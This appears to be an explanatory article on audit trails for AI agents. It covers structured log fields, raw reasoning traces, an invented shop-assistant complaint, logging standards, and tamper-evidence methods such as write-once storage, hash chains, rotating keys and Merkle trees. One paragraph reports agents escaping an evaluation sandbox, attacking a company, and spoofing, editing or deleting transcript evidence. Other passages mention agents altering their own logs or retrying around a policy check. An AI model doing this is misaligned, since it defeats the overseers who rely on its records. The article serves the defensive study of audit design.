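# Audit logs for AI decisions: tamper-evident records, structured fields and the protection of raw reasoning

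## Audit trails, reasoning traces and the people who read them

An audit trail is a chronological record from which someone who was not present can later work out what happened. Accountants, hospitals, drug manufacturers, financial markets and computer security teams all keep them. The fullest definition under *audit trail* in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires a record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation "from inception to results". The glossary's *audit log* entry requires only a chronological record of system activities over a given period. Many people use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters because an accurate list of activities may still not let a reader reconstruct what happened.

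AI agents are models that act through software tools as well as producing text, so an investigator has more to reconstruct than with a simple chatbot. An agent may search a database, read the results, call another program and change its plan, while its user sees little more than the final message. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore makes auditability a principle for agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

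### The harness and the model's reasoning

A language model on its own only generates text. The harness is the software that turns this text into action. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes it as managing data retrieval, running the tools and feeding the results back to the model. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) also counts permissions, memory and policy checks as part of the harness, since these determine what the model's output can change in the world. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness also writes the record of the run, which matters to an auditor because the evidence then comes from one of the components under investigation.

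Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. They restate the problem, try an approach, drop it and try another. This text is called the reasoning trace, and it is "raw" if nobody has edited it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives its length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) per response. It is an open question whether the trace gives the actual reasons for the answer.

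Customers of the large providers mostly do not see a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI does not expose the raw tokens but offers a reasoning summary, a shortened rewriting of the trace, on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which no setting returns the raw text and the company's recent models return no readable reasoning by default. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, so an investigator who quotes it is quoting text that the reasoning model neither wrote nor received.

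Both companies can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's software sends back on later turns so that the model can continue from it. A business can store this ciphertext but cannot read it. A business that runs a model on its own machines may be able to read the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers a model whose weights anyone can download, recommends a convention that returns the raw trace by default. What an operator can put in its audit trail therefore depends partly on where the model runs. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* advises security managers to record "model reasoning", which a company using a hosted model cannot do if the phrase means the raw trace. However, the article defines the phrase more loosely, as the data, context, guardrails and policy rules behind a decision, and a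 harness can record much of that without any trace.

### The support-assistant example

The following case is invented. A shop runs a support assistant on a hosted model, and a customer wants to know whether a pair of boots runs small. Five events make up the exchange:

1. Request: the customer asks her question, politely.
2. Retrieval: the harness searches the shop's customer reviews and passes one to the model. The review answers the question. It also contains a slur.
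3. Draft: the model writes a reply that quotes the review, slur included.
4. Filter verdict: an output filter, a separate program that checks replies before they go out, classifies the draft as hateful and blocks it.
5. Delivered reply: the harness sends a stock refusal in its place, to the effect that the assistant cannot respond to abusive messages.

The customer has abused nobody, and she complains.

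### Log, trace and trail

The shop's software has probably produced an application log of the exchange, though programmers create such logs to find faults rather than to investigate complaints. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) describes the entries as free or loosely structured text that appears wherever programmers choose to include it, with no guarantee of completeness, consistency or protection against tampering. For the boots question, the log might contain two lines, one for the incoming message and one for a "blocked" result from the filter. An engineer could tell from these lines that the filter is running, but to anyone else they would suggest that the customer had sent an abusive message.

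A debugging trace shows how events are connected. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project for instrumenting software, lists traces beside logs and metrics as signals for troubleshooting. A trace is made up of spans, each covering one operation. OpenTelemetry notes that spans have an explicit hierarchy, whereas a single log event doesn't show how it relates to the others. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says an agent's trace should link the prompts, retrieved context, tool calls and policy decisions that led to an output, so that the reader can follow how a decision was made. In the shop's case, such a trace would connect the slur in the draft to the review, which is most of what the customer needs.

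The shop's trace may still fall short of an audit trail. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised it, which policy permitted it or who can retract it. The shop's trace might not record which version of the filter was in force. The shop could also delete the trace after two weeks, or an engineer could edit it. Tallam asks four things of audit records that ordinary logs do not provide: every record follows the same schema, every decision produces a record, any later alteration is detectable, and a reader who has only some of the records can still put limits on what the system might have done. Under the last and least familiar requirement, if the draft entry is missing from the shop's trail, an auditor should be able to see that it is missing rather than conclude that the model drafted nothing. Tallam tested this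 property on a thousand synthetic workflows and it held in all of them, which supports the logic of the design but does not show how well it would work in a running business.

The word "trace" also has a third use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses it for the whole transcript of a test run, including tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, an audit trail that consists only of what the model wrote is not enough to establish whether the model did what it said.

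### What "immutable" means

Guidance on audit trails often requires them to be immutable, but people use the word for two different guarantees. The first is that storage accepts new entries and refuses edits and deletions. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, describes append-only, tamper-proof logging of this kind, and TechTarget would likewise allow no changes except appended information. The second guarantee is that changes can be detected, and records that provide it are usually called tamper-evident. In Tallam's design, the system signs each record and links the records with hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data, so that editing, removing or reordering records leaves a detectable mismatch. Corrections are added as new records that refer to the old ones. This design does not stop an administrator from deleting the file.

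For a customer outside the shop, a hash chain is more useful than storage that blocks edits. Such storage protects records only while its administrators leave the settings alone, and the customer cannot see those settings. She, or an expert acting for her, can check a hash chain if someone beyond the shop's control holds a later record or a copy of the latest hash. Otherwise, the shop could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

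Neither guarantee covers what happens before a record is written. According to Dai and colleagues, a seal shows only that a record has not changed since the harness wrote it, so the original record could still be false. Tallam's design also allows the system to redact a field just before sealing, when policy forbids storing it in plain text. That is sensible for personal data, but it means a record can pass every integrity check even if information was removed before sealing.

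### The readers

Shi and DiFranzo treat accountability as a procedure in which a forum can question an actor, judge it and require a correction. A log may serve as evidence in that procedure but cannot replace it. What the log needs to contain therefore depends partly on who is asking the questions.

| Reader | General question | In the support case |
|---|---|---|
| User | Why did this happen to me, and who can put it right? | Did my message cause the refusal? |
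| Operator (the business that runs the assistant) | What failed, and is it still failing? | Do we clean up the reviews, adjust the filter or rewrite the refusal? |
| Model provider | Did the model misbehave, and will it do so for other customers? | Why did the model copy the slur when a paraphrase would have done? |
| Outside auditor | Does the record match what the system did? | Are all five events here, as they occurred? |
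| Regulator or court | Who is responsible, under which rule, and what is this record worth as evidence? | Did the shop treat the customer unfairly, and can it prove its version? |

Shi and DiFranzo add people who never used the system but are affected by its actions. In the example, that could be the person who wrote the review, whose words are now in an audit trail as well as on the product page. Such a person may need to know only which action involved them, under what authority it was taken, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected.

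Records help readers who were not present to work out what went wrong. Dai and colleagues gave three language models the records of 140 runs on coding tasks, and the models identified the underlying fault in 91, 74 and 81 per cent of runs. With only the finished code, they did so in 17 per cent or less. The true rates may be somewhat lower, since human annotators who regraded a sample were stricter than the automatic graders. But the records in circulation mostly suit developers. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers, and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action, and it was a general work on contestable AI, not about a particular agent system. One person did the main coding of the documents, which were chosen for their technical detail and do not show what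 companies do privately. Still, a gap of 37 to one would be hard to explain by sampling.

### Three demands on one record

The customer's complaint puts three demands on the shop's record.

The audit trail should be complete. If it records only the customer's polite question, the finding of hate speech and the delivered reply, it doesn't explain how the question led to the finding, and a hurried reader will blame the customer. The missing entries, the retrieval and the draft, contain the slur and show that it didn't come from her.

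The audit trail should be unaltered. A shop may have decent reasons to change it. Staff may not want a slur in a file that colleagues open every day, or a reviewer may ask the shop to delete everything he wrote. Such requests will become more common as the trail holds more. But if the shop edits entries after a complaint, even with good intentions, customers have no reason to believe the rest.

The customer should also be able to read the record without seeing the reasoning trace, which may repeat the slur, quote the shop's confidential instructions to the model or mention what other reviewers wrote. Shi and DiFranzo note more generally that a full record may expose sensitive data or proprietary reasoning, while a compressed summary may omit the evidence that someone needs to contest a decision. The Singapore Consensus asks developers for both a log that captures reasoning traces and rejected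 plans, and an interface where end users can inspect what the agent did on their behalf.

Shi and DiFranzo's remedy is to derive a separate view for each kind of reader from one common record, with the same identifier on every view. The shared identifier would help the customer name the event she is disputing. She still could not check that the shop's extract is faithful to the sealed original, because an extract with parts removed no longer matches the hash of the whole. She would have to trust the shop or have a way to verify one part of the record without seeing the rest.

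Much of the disagreement is about what to do with the raw reasoning trace. There are four positions, some of them compatible, since a provider can keep a trace for investigators and still hide it from users. Some people would preserve the raw trace for investigators, under restricted access, because nobody can know in advance which part of it will matter. Others would replace it with structured fields, which are named slots with fixed types of value, such as one for where the toxic content entered. They argue that these fields give investigators what they need with less exposure. Some would withhold the trace from users because they think its risks to privacy, security and the provider's interests outweigh what a user would learn from it. Others would show it because they think a person affected by a decision, like the customer with her boots, should be able to read the reasoning that came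 before it.

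## What an audit trail should record

The dispute over raw reasoning concerns only one item in the trail, and an investigator will learn little from that item without the others. If the shop had kept only the prompt and the answer from the boots complaint, several different runs would fit them. The filter may have misjudged the customer's own message, the model may have produced the slur unprompted, the draft may have quoted a review, or the harness may have sent the wrong stock reply. Each of these needs a different fix. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, reports the same difficulty with agents in general, because even a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it, whether the tool calls were justified or how stored memories shaped it.

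To find out what the model wrote for this customer, the shop needs a stored copy of the draft, because recording the settings and running the system again may not reproduce it. A language model normally draws each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same prompt can produce the slur once and a harmless paraphrase the next time. Setting the randomness to zero makes a match more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Providers process many customers' requests together, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which of two closely ranked words the model picks, after which the texts diverge. Vendors may also patch or retrain a model that is already in service, as Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, and the reviewer may have edited his review. The shop could still estimate how often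 the model copies the slur by giving it the same review a hundred times.

### The questions each entry should answer

An audit trail should first record who asked for an action and under whose authority. In the shop this is simple, because a customer typed a question and the harness acted for her. It becomes harder when agents pass work to one another. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes agent A delegating a task to agent B, which picks a third-party skill (a packaged capability that an agent can load). The skill then calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. A log of B's call identifies the immediate caller but leaves out both A and the reason the skill was running. The entry should therefore include the whole chain, back to the person or organisation that started it. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposal at the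 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, attributes much of the difficulty to existing logs and authorisation systems lacking a shared way to connect a user's intent, the delegations and the resulting action across organisations. A related IETF draft would have each participant generate its own audit records.

The audit trail should also record which version of the system was running. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs the model version, prompt templates, generation settings and state of the rollout on the day of the conversation. In many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose giving version numbers to prompts, search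 indexes, safety policies and tool schemas (the descriptions of what inputs each tool accepts), so that every change has an author and a date. The trail should include changes to the system prompt even when the model stays the same, because they also change the system.

The trail should also preserve the inputs the model received. For retrieved documents, this means saving a copy or an identifier that leads to a fixed copy, because a link to a product review shows only the page's current contents. Wang and colleagues caution that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. The boots review both supported the answer about sizing and introduced the slur. A list of inputs shows an investigator what could have influenced the draft, but she still has to work out which inputs did.

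The name of a tool is rarely enough to show what the system did. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log which shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The query is an argument, an input the agent passes to a tool, and arguments often determine whether an action was harmless. An entry that records only "send email" could describe a routine message to a client or a leak to a newspaper.

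Blocked attempts, retries, fallbacks and approvals need their own entries, in addition to a record of whether each action succeeded or failed. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that read customer records and sent an email, but only after a policy check had blocked a different email and a person had approved the reworded second attempt. If the trail contains only the records query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

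Each entry needs a time and a correlation identifier, a shared label that connects records of the same action in different systems. Times alone will not match these records reliably, because two computers' clocks may disagree and a busy system may send several emails in the same second.

### Approvals, waivers and confirmations

Someone approves the system to operate in its current form, and someone may also approve a particular action. Development tools usually log training runs and deployments automatically, but the decision to go ahead may be recorded only in an email. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording these decisions in the same chronological log as the technical events, using three types of entry. An *Approval* authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A *RiskWaiver* permits a departure from a standard control within a stated time or scope. An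 *Attestation* is a statement that someone takes responsibility for, such as that an evaluation was complete. Each entry records who made the decision, why, which models or deployments it covers, any constraints, and supporting documents such as a risk assessment.

Waivers are easy to overlook and can change the outcome of an investigation. Suppose the shop screens reviews for slurs before the assistant can search them, but a manager suspended the screening for two weeks during a sale. An investigator who found the screening rule and an unscreened review, but not the waiver, would conclude that the software had failed. With the waiver, the investigator could see who accepted the risk and why, and whether the suspension had ended before the customer asked about her boots.

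Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that existing development tools can produce such entries. Its command-line tool lets compliance staff record a decision without changing the application's code. Ojewale and colleagues leave open whether auditors would use the entries and whether keeping them would change anyone's behaviour. They also accept that a trail shows the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another. Nian and colleagues object that the scheme follows a model from training to deployment and monitoring but covers little of an agent's tool calls, retries and handoffs. The objection is mostly fair. The scheme does have an event for a triggered guardrail, which would suit the shop's filter, but the library's entries for live requests contain only hashes, response times and an optional preview that the operator can redact by default. An investigator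 looking for the slur would need the shop's fuller internal logs.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes approval of a specific action from a click in the agent's interface. Its example is an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, an authorisation server (a separate system that issues permissions) logged at 10:02:11 that a named user had approved that recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway delivered a matching message four seconds later. For another email, to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server has no record of a permission covering the message. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the second email violated the firm's policy, provided the server's log is complete for the period. The confirmation shows only that something happened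 in the agent's interface under the user's account. Even a proper permission would not show what the user understood when she approved the email.

### The five dimensions of "Auditable Agents"

Nian and colleagues work out what the record must contain from the verdict an auditor must be able to reach. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c its context, ν whether it complied with a stated policy, r who or what was responsible, and σ the record's protection against alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the system.

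| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases observed; total length of the unobserved phases |
| Policy checkability | Can an auditor decide compliance? | Share of policies decidable from the record |
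| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with the full chain of responsibility |
| Evidence integrity | Can an auditor trust the record? | Four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed |

Of the two measures for actions, coverage detects missing events and record fidelity detects missing fields in the events that were recorded. If all five events in the boots exchange count as relevant, the shop's original two-line log has a coverage of 2/5, or 0.4. Suppose each event needs four fields, the request line has all four, and the "blocked" line has only one. Record fidelity is the average over the recorded events, so it is (4/4 + 1/4)/2, or about 0.63. A log with a nearly empty entry for every event would have perfect coverage and a fidelity near zero. The lifecycle measures also detect different faults. A system that misses one phase in ten may have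 lost a single step or a thousand, and you need the total length of the gap to tell which.

Computing lifecycle coverage requires knowing which phases occurred, but a missing phase looks the same in the record whether it never happened or nobody logged it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but they leave the measurement problem open.

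The most useful result from Nian and colleagues is about policy checkability, or whether a record contains enough information to decide if a policy was followed. A policy here is a rule that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Checking a record against a policy has three possible outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable. The policy is undecidable if a field needed to decide it is missing from every entry that could bear on the question. Nian and colleagues say themselves that this result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from the definitions, because a decision requires the recorded fields, taken together, to include every needed field. More entries therefore cannot make up for a missing field. For example, a log that never records recipients cannot settle a rule about recipients, however many entries it has. Operators should write down the policies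 first and derive the fields from them.

The method works only for mechanical rules, so it cannot handle a policy such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer". Nian and colleagues do not say what score is good enough, and they have not run a complete audit of any one system. Their argument that five dimensions are enough is informal.

Aegis, a program by Nian and colleagues, intercepts each tool call before it runs and records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. In the developers' own test of 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. They cite Aegis to answer the common objection that so much recording would be too slow or expensive. The result is enough to answer the objection about speed for this kind of record, but it doesn't cover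 the cost of storage or of protecting what the record contains.

Reconstructing missing records afterwards is a poor substitute for keeping them. Another of the group's methods hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as it is written, so that an auditor with the right key can work out which agent wrote which passage. With groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, the figure was 21 to 25 per cent. The method can sometimes identify who wrote a passage, but it can't recover an argument or an approval that left no trace in the surviving text, and it works only if the operator set it up before the run.

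Nian and colleagues condense the framework into an Auditability Card, a short disclosure that a developer could publish with an agent. It has six questions:

1. Which policy-relevant actions does the system record?
2. Which phases of a run does the record cover?
3. Which policies can an auditor check mechanically?
4. How much of the chain of responsibility is available?
5. What protects the record from modification?
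6. What happens when logs are missing or detached from the output?

According to the sample card for Aegis, the tool only partly covers the chain of delegation and has no built-in way to recover missing logs. A buyer could learn more from those two disclosures than from a general assurance that the product is auditable.

### What rules and drafts require

The law is much less specific than this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products covered by Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 set these dates when it amended the Act in July 2026. The shop's assistant would probably fall under neither annex. Zhao and colleagues object that Article 12 doesn't specify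 which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

Technical standards may fill some of that gap. ISO/IEC 24970 will cover logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft on the same subject. According to Zhao and colleagues, in September 2026 the ISO text was a final draft and the European one was awaiting approval, so operators had no published version of either to follow.

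The IETF's draft on AI identity management, known as AIMS, is more concrete. It grew out of Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which combines existing standards for identifying software and granting it permissions. A working group had adopted that text and replaced it with AIMS by September 2026. AIMS is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty. Its minimum audit record has seven items, which a companion IETF proposal lists from the earlier text:

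- the authenticated identifier of the agent
- the delegated subject, meaning the person or system for whom it acts
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorisation decision
- a timestamp and correlation identifier
- the attestation or risk state (evidence about the condition of the system at the time)
- any later remediation or revocation.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the list requires the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. For their example of the email to the press, a record that followed the list would include the agent, the user, the email tool, the decision and the time, but not the recipient. The companion IETF proposal partly addresses this. Its signed record commits, by hash, to the exact bytes of the request that the system authorised, and a paired record does the same for the request that it dispatched. An auditor could then detect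 a change of recipient between authorisation and sending, but would still need the request itself to learn who the recipient was, because a hash does not reveal it.

Amazon Web Services recommends a simpler list of seven standard fields in *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*. The list includes a "decision rationale" but no separate field for arguments. The table compares these lists with the core schema of Ojewale and colleagues.

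| Question | Ojewale and colleagues | AIMS | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked, with what authority? | Actor | Agent, delegated subject, authorisation decision | Agent ID, session ID |
| Which versions were in force? | Model, dataset and deployment IDs | No version field; attestation or risk state | None |
| What did the model see? | Free-form details | None | None |
| What did it do? | Event type; free-form details | Tool and action, no arguments | Operation type |
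| Who approved? | Separate approval, waiver and attestation entries | Authorisation decision | None |
| What resulted? | Free-form details | Later remediation or revocation | Outcome |
| When? | Timestamp | Timestamp, correlation identifier | Timestamp, trace ID |

None of the lists has a dedicated field for what the model saw. The omission is understandable in AIMS, which deals with identity and permission, but that field matters most for the boots complaint. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI come closer. In late 2025, when they were still marked as under development, they had standard names for the model, the input and output messages, and the arguments of tool calls. But the messages and arguments were optional, and an operator had to switch them on. A shop that accepted the defaults could follow the conventions and still have no copy of the review or the draft.

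### The boots exchange as five entries

The five entries below cover the invented exchange from request to reply. All would carry the same run identifier, R-88. Approval A-7 is a separate entry from some weeks earlier, when the support manager accepted the filter's policy and threshold.

| Entry and time | Actor and authority | Versions in force | Input | Action and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
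| 1. Request, 14:02:07 | Customer, session S-41 | Chat page v30 | None | Ask whether the boots run small | Run R-88 starts |
| 2. Retrieval, 14:02:08 | Harness, for S-41 | Search tool schema v4 | Entry 1 | Search reviews: product 118, topic "sizing", limit 1 | Review 552, copy stored |
| 3. Draft, 14:02:11 | Model, for S-41 | Model release of 4 August, system prompt v12 | Entries 1 and 2 | Write a reply | Draft quoting review 552, copy stored |
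| 4. Filter verdict, 14:02:12 | Filter, under approval A-7 | Filter v7, policy v3 | Entry 3 | Classify the text, threshold 0.8 | Hateful; block |
| 5. Delivered reply, 14:02:13 | Harness, for S-41 | Refusal template v2 | Entry 4 | Send the template to S-41 | Delivered |

A reader can find where the slur came from by following the inputs back from the verdict to the draft and then to the review, even though no field labels the source.

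If entry 4 lacked its input, an auditor might be unable to tell whether the shop had followed its own rules. For example, a rule might allow the shop to send the refusal about abusive messages only if the customer wrote the text that the filter blocked. To check this rule, the auditor needs the verdict, the text that the filter checked and the author of that text. The full entry shows that the filter checked the model's draft, so the shop broke the rule. Without the input, the verdict could refer to the draft or to the customer's message. The times suggest the draft, but a filter may also check incoming messages and return a late result. The auditor therefore can't determine whether the shop broke the rule, even though all five entries remain and four are intact. Zhao and colleagues advise auditors in such a case to report the result as undecidable and name the missing record, since a gap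 in the evidence does not establish a violation.

Other omissions would leave other questions unanswered. If none of the entries gave the session, the shop could not connect the run to the customer who complained. Without the filter's version in entry 4, nobody could tell whether last week's update had since fixed the filter that judged her or was already in place. Without the arguments in entry 2, an engineer could not tell whether the harness requested reviews, or requested product details and received a review by mistake. Without approval A-7, the log would not show who was responsible for the threshold of 0.8. Without the result in entry 5, the shop could show that it sent a refusal but not that the customer received it. And if another shopper had reported the review that same afternoon, the time on entry 2 would be the only evidence of whether the shop already knew about the slur when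 its assistant retrieved the review.

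## How a log is made tamper-evident

The five entries show that the slur came from a review, but the customer complains days after the harness wrote them, and somebody may have changed them in the meantime. An outsider might break into the logging machine and erase the signs of the break-in. The agent might alter its own record if its tools can write to the log files. An administrator with legitimate access to the storage might remove an embarrassing entry. The shop, as operator, controls the machines, accounts and keys, and has the strongest motive to change the entries once a complaint arrives.

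Agents have already tried to tamper with records of their actions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation got around their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In their investigation, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. Brömme (2026) cites the investigation in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* and concludes that evidence about an agent should not depend only on records in an environment that the agent can influence.

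A log is much easier to protect from the agent than from the owner of the machine. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records what agents do on a personal computer. Its guarantees hold against an agent with ordinary permissions. A person with root access, which gives full control of the operating system, can stop the program, edit the stored records and rebuild the log around them. Zhang says that PunkGo does not defend against this. A buyer who reads that a product's logs are tamper-evident should therefore ask whose tampering they are designed to reveal.

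### Write-once storage

The simplest protection is storage that blocks edits, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). Amazon's cloud storage offers it as Object Lock, and AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two retention modes, one much stronger than the other.

In governance mode, most users cannot overwrite or delete a locked file, but an administrator with a particular permission can. Amazon's web console sends the override by default, so an administrator with that permission can delete a locked file there without any extra step. In compliance mode, no user can delete the file or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, who owns the account. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the AWS account. AWS recommends compliance mode for agents' audit trails.

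The shop could also place a legal hold on the file when the complaint arrives. A hold has no end date, but any user with the right permission can lift it, so on its own it gives the customer little assurance.

A lock covers only one version of a file. A user can still save a newer version under the same name or issue an ordinary delete command. The storage will report that the deletion succeeded, but it only places a "delete marker" on top of the locked version, which remains stored. An auditor who requests the file by name may therefore get an edited copy or nothing, and needs to list every version to find the original.

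The lock takes effect only when the file reaches the storage. If the shop's server collects entries for an hour before uploading them, anyone who controls the server can edit them during that hour.

Still, write-once storage can prevent the deletion of log entries, which the methods below cannot. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can do this, and that it takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout.

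### Hash chains

SHA-256, the hash function in most of the systems described here, turns data of any length into 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records that have the same hash.

A hash chain applies the function to each record together with the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function and || means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h_0, often a row of zeros. For the boots exchange this gives:

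- h_1 = H(h_0 || request)
- h_2 = H(h_1 || retrieval)
- h_3 = H(h_2 || draft)
- h_4 = H(h_3 || filter verdict)
- h_5 = H(h_4 || delivered reply)

If an employee replaces the slur in entry 3's draft with asterisks, a checker who recomputes the entry's hash gets a value that doesn't match the stored h_3. If the employee has also replaced h_3, the mismatch moves to entry 4, because the stored h_4 was computed from the old h_3. Replacing h_4 moves the mismatch to entry 5. Deleting an entry or swapping two causes a mismatch in the same way. The last entry is an exception because nothing follows it. Anyone who alters it and replaces its hash, or deletes it, leaves a chain that still passes the check.

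The software that writes a log record and the software that later checks it must hash exactly the same bytes. JSON, the usual text format for log records, allows the same fields to be written in a different order or the same number in a different way, and either difference changes the hash. A logging system therefore needs a canonical form, a fixed set of rules for turning a record into bytes. Without one, a software update could cause a check to fail even if nobody had tampered with the record.

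The bigger weakness is that the formula contains no secret. If the shop edits the draft and then recomputes h_3, h_4 and h_5, the new chain is as valid as the old one. An ordinary computer could recompute a chain of a million entries within a minute or so.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the log's latest hash and the number of entries it covers, in this case h_5 and 5. A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores checkpoints. If a witness received this checkpoint at 14:03 and the shop rewrote the chain a week later, the rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the one the witness holds. The witness can also use the number of entries to detect that the shop has dropped the last one. The witness never needs to see the customer's question or the review.

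The open-source package halo-record is a small example of this arrangement. Brian Kuan wrote it in Python for companies that sell AI agents and have to answer their customers' security questions. The package writes each tool call, model call, data access or approval as one line in a file. To compute a line's hash, it adds the previous line's hash to the record, puts the record into a canonical form and applies SHA-256. Anyone can repeat the calculation without a key. An optional command sends a witness only the number of records and the latest hash. The package also includes a demonstration in which the reader deletes a line and the report flags the loss.

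A witness can show that records have disappeared since the last checkpoint, but not that the software failed to write a record, so the documentation goes too far when it says a witness can establish that the log is complete. It is right that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. This gives him a financial interest in the argument for an outside witness, but the argument doesn't depend on who runs it. He describes the current users as mostly engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

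The package also logs a hash and a redacted summary of each call's arguments instead of the raw arguments, so the shop would have to keep the originals elsewhere.

### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder can recompute a plain hash chain as easily as the log's owner can. Adding a secret key to the calculation doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the logging machine, because the machine needs the key to write entries. Schneier and Kelsey published a scheme in 1998 that changes the key after every entry and destroys the old one. A journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, followed in 1999.

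The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere begin by sharing a first key. Leaving out the encryption that the scheme also provides, the logging machine then does the following for entry j:

1. It adds the entry to a hash chain and obtains the chain's new value, Y_j.
2. It uses the current key, A_j, to compute an authentication code, Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j). Only someone who has A_j can produce this code.
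3. It derives the next key by hashing the current one: A_(j+1) = H(A_j).
4. It erases A_j.

A hash function is easy to compute forwards and infeasible to reverse, so someone who finds key A_4 can work out A_5 and A_6 but not A_3. The trusted machine has the first key, so it can derive all the others.

Suppose an intruder takes over the shop's logging machine just after it has logged the draft as entry 3 and replaced A_3 with A_4. The intruder finds A_4 and can forge every entry from the filter verdict onward. Changing the draft would require a new authentication code under A_3, which no longer exists on the machine. The intruder can delete the draft but cannot put a valid entry in its place, so the trusted machine will find the gap when it next checks the log. Schneier and Kelsey note a narrow exception in a footnote: an intruder who arrives before the machine has replaced A_3 can still rewrite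 entry 3.

The scheme therefore protects only entries written before an attacker takes control of the machine. Schneier and Kelsey accept this limit, since a machine under an attacker's control will record whatever the attacker wants. They also say the scheme isn't worth using if the logging machine has a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted machine, because it can send each entry there as it occurs. Most web shops have such a connection. The scheme's changing keys are more useful on a device that is often offline, such as the electronic wallet in Schneier and Kelsey's paper, which contacts a bank only now and then. Deletions go unnoticed for longer when the device makes contact less often.

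The scheme also gives little protection to the customer with the boots. Anyone who has the keys to check the authentication codes can also forge them, so the shop cannot let her check the log herself. The shop could also secretly keep the first key instead of erasing it, and use it to rewrite the log from the beginning, as long as the trusted machine had not yet received a copy.

One of Schneier and Kelsey's extensions partly addresses this. Several logging machines send each other the current values of their hash chains, and each writes the others' values into its own log. Someone who wants to rewrite one log must then alter the others as well.

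### Merkle trees

To confirm that an old entry in a hash chain belongs to the latest checkpoint, a witness must process everything recorded between the two. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that for a hash chain of 80 million events, the proof for a randomly chosen event would contain 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. A proof in their own design needed about 3 kilobytes.

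Their design arranges the hashes as a Merkle tree, a structure that was already in use for data that doesn't change. Each record has its own hash, called a leaf. The software hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. If L_1 to L_5 are the leaves for the boots exchange, the tree is:

- N_12 = H(L_1 || L_2)
- N_34 = H(L_3 || L_4)
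- N_1234 = H(N_12 || N_34)
- root = H(N_1234 || L_5)

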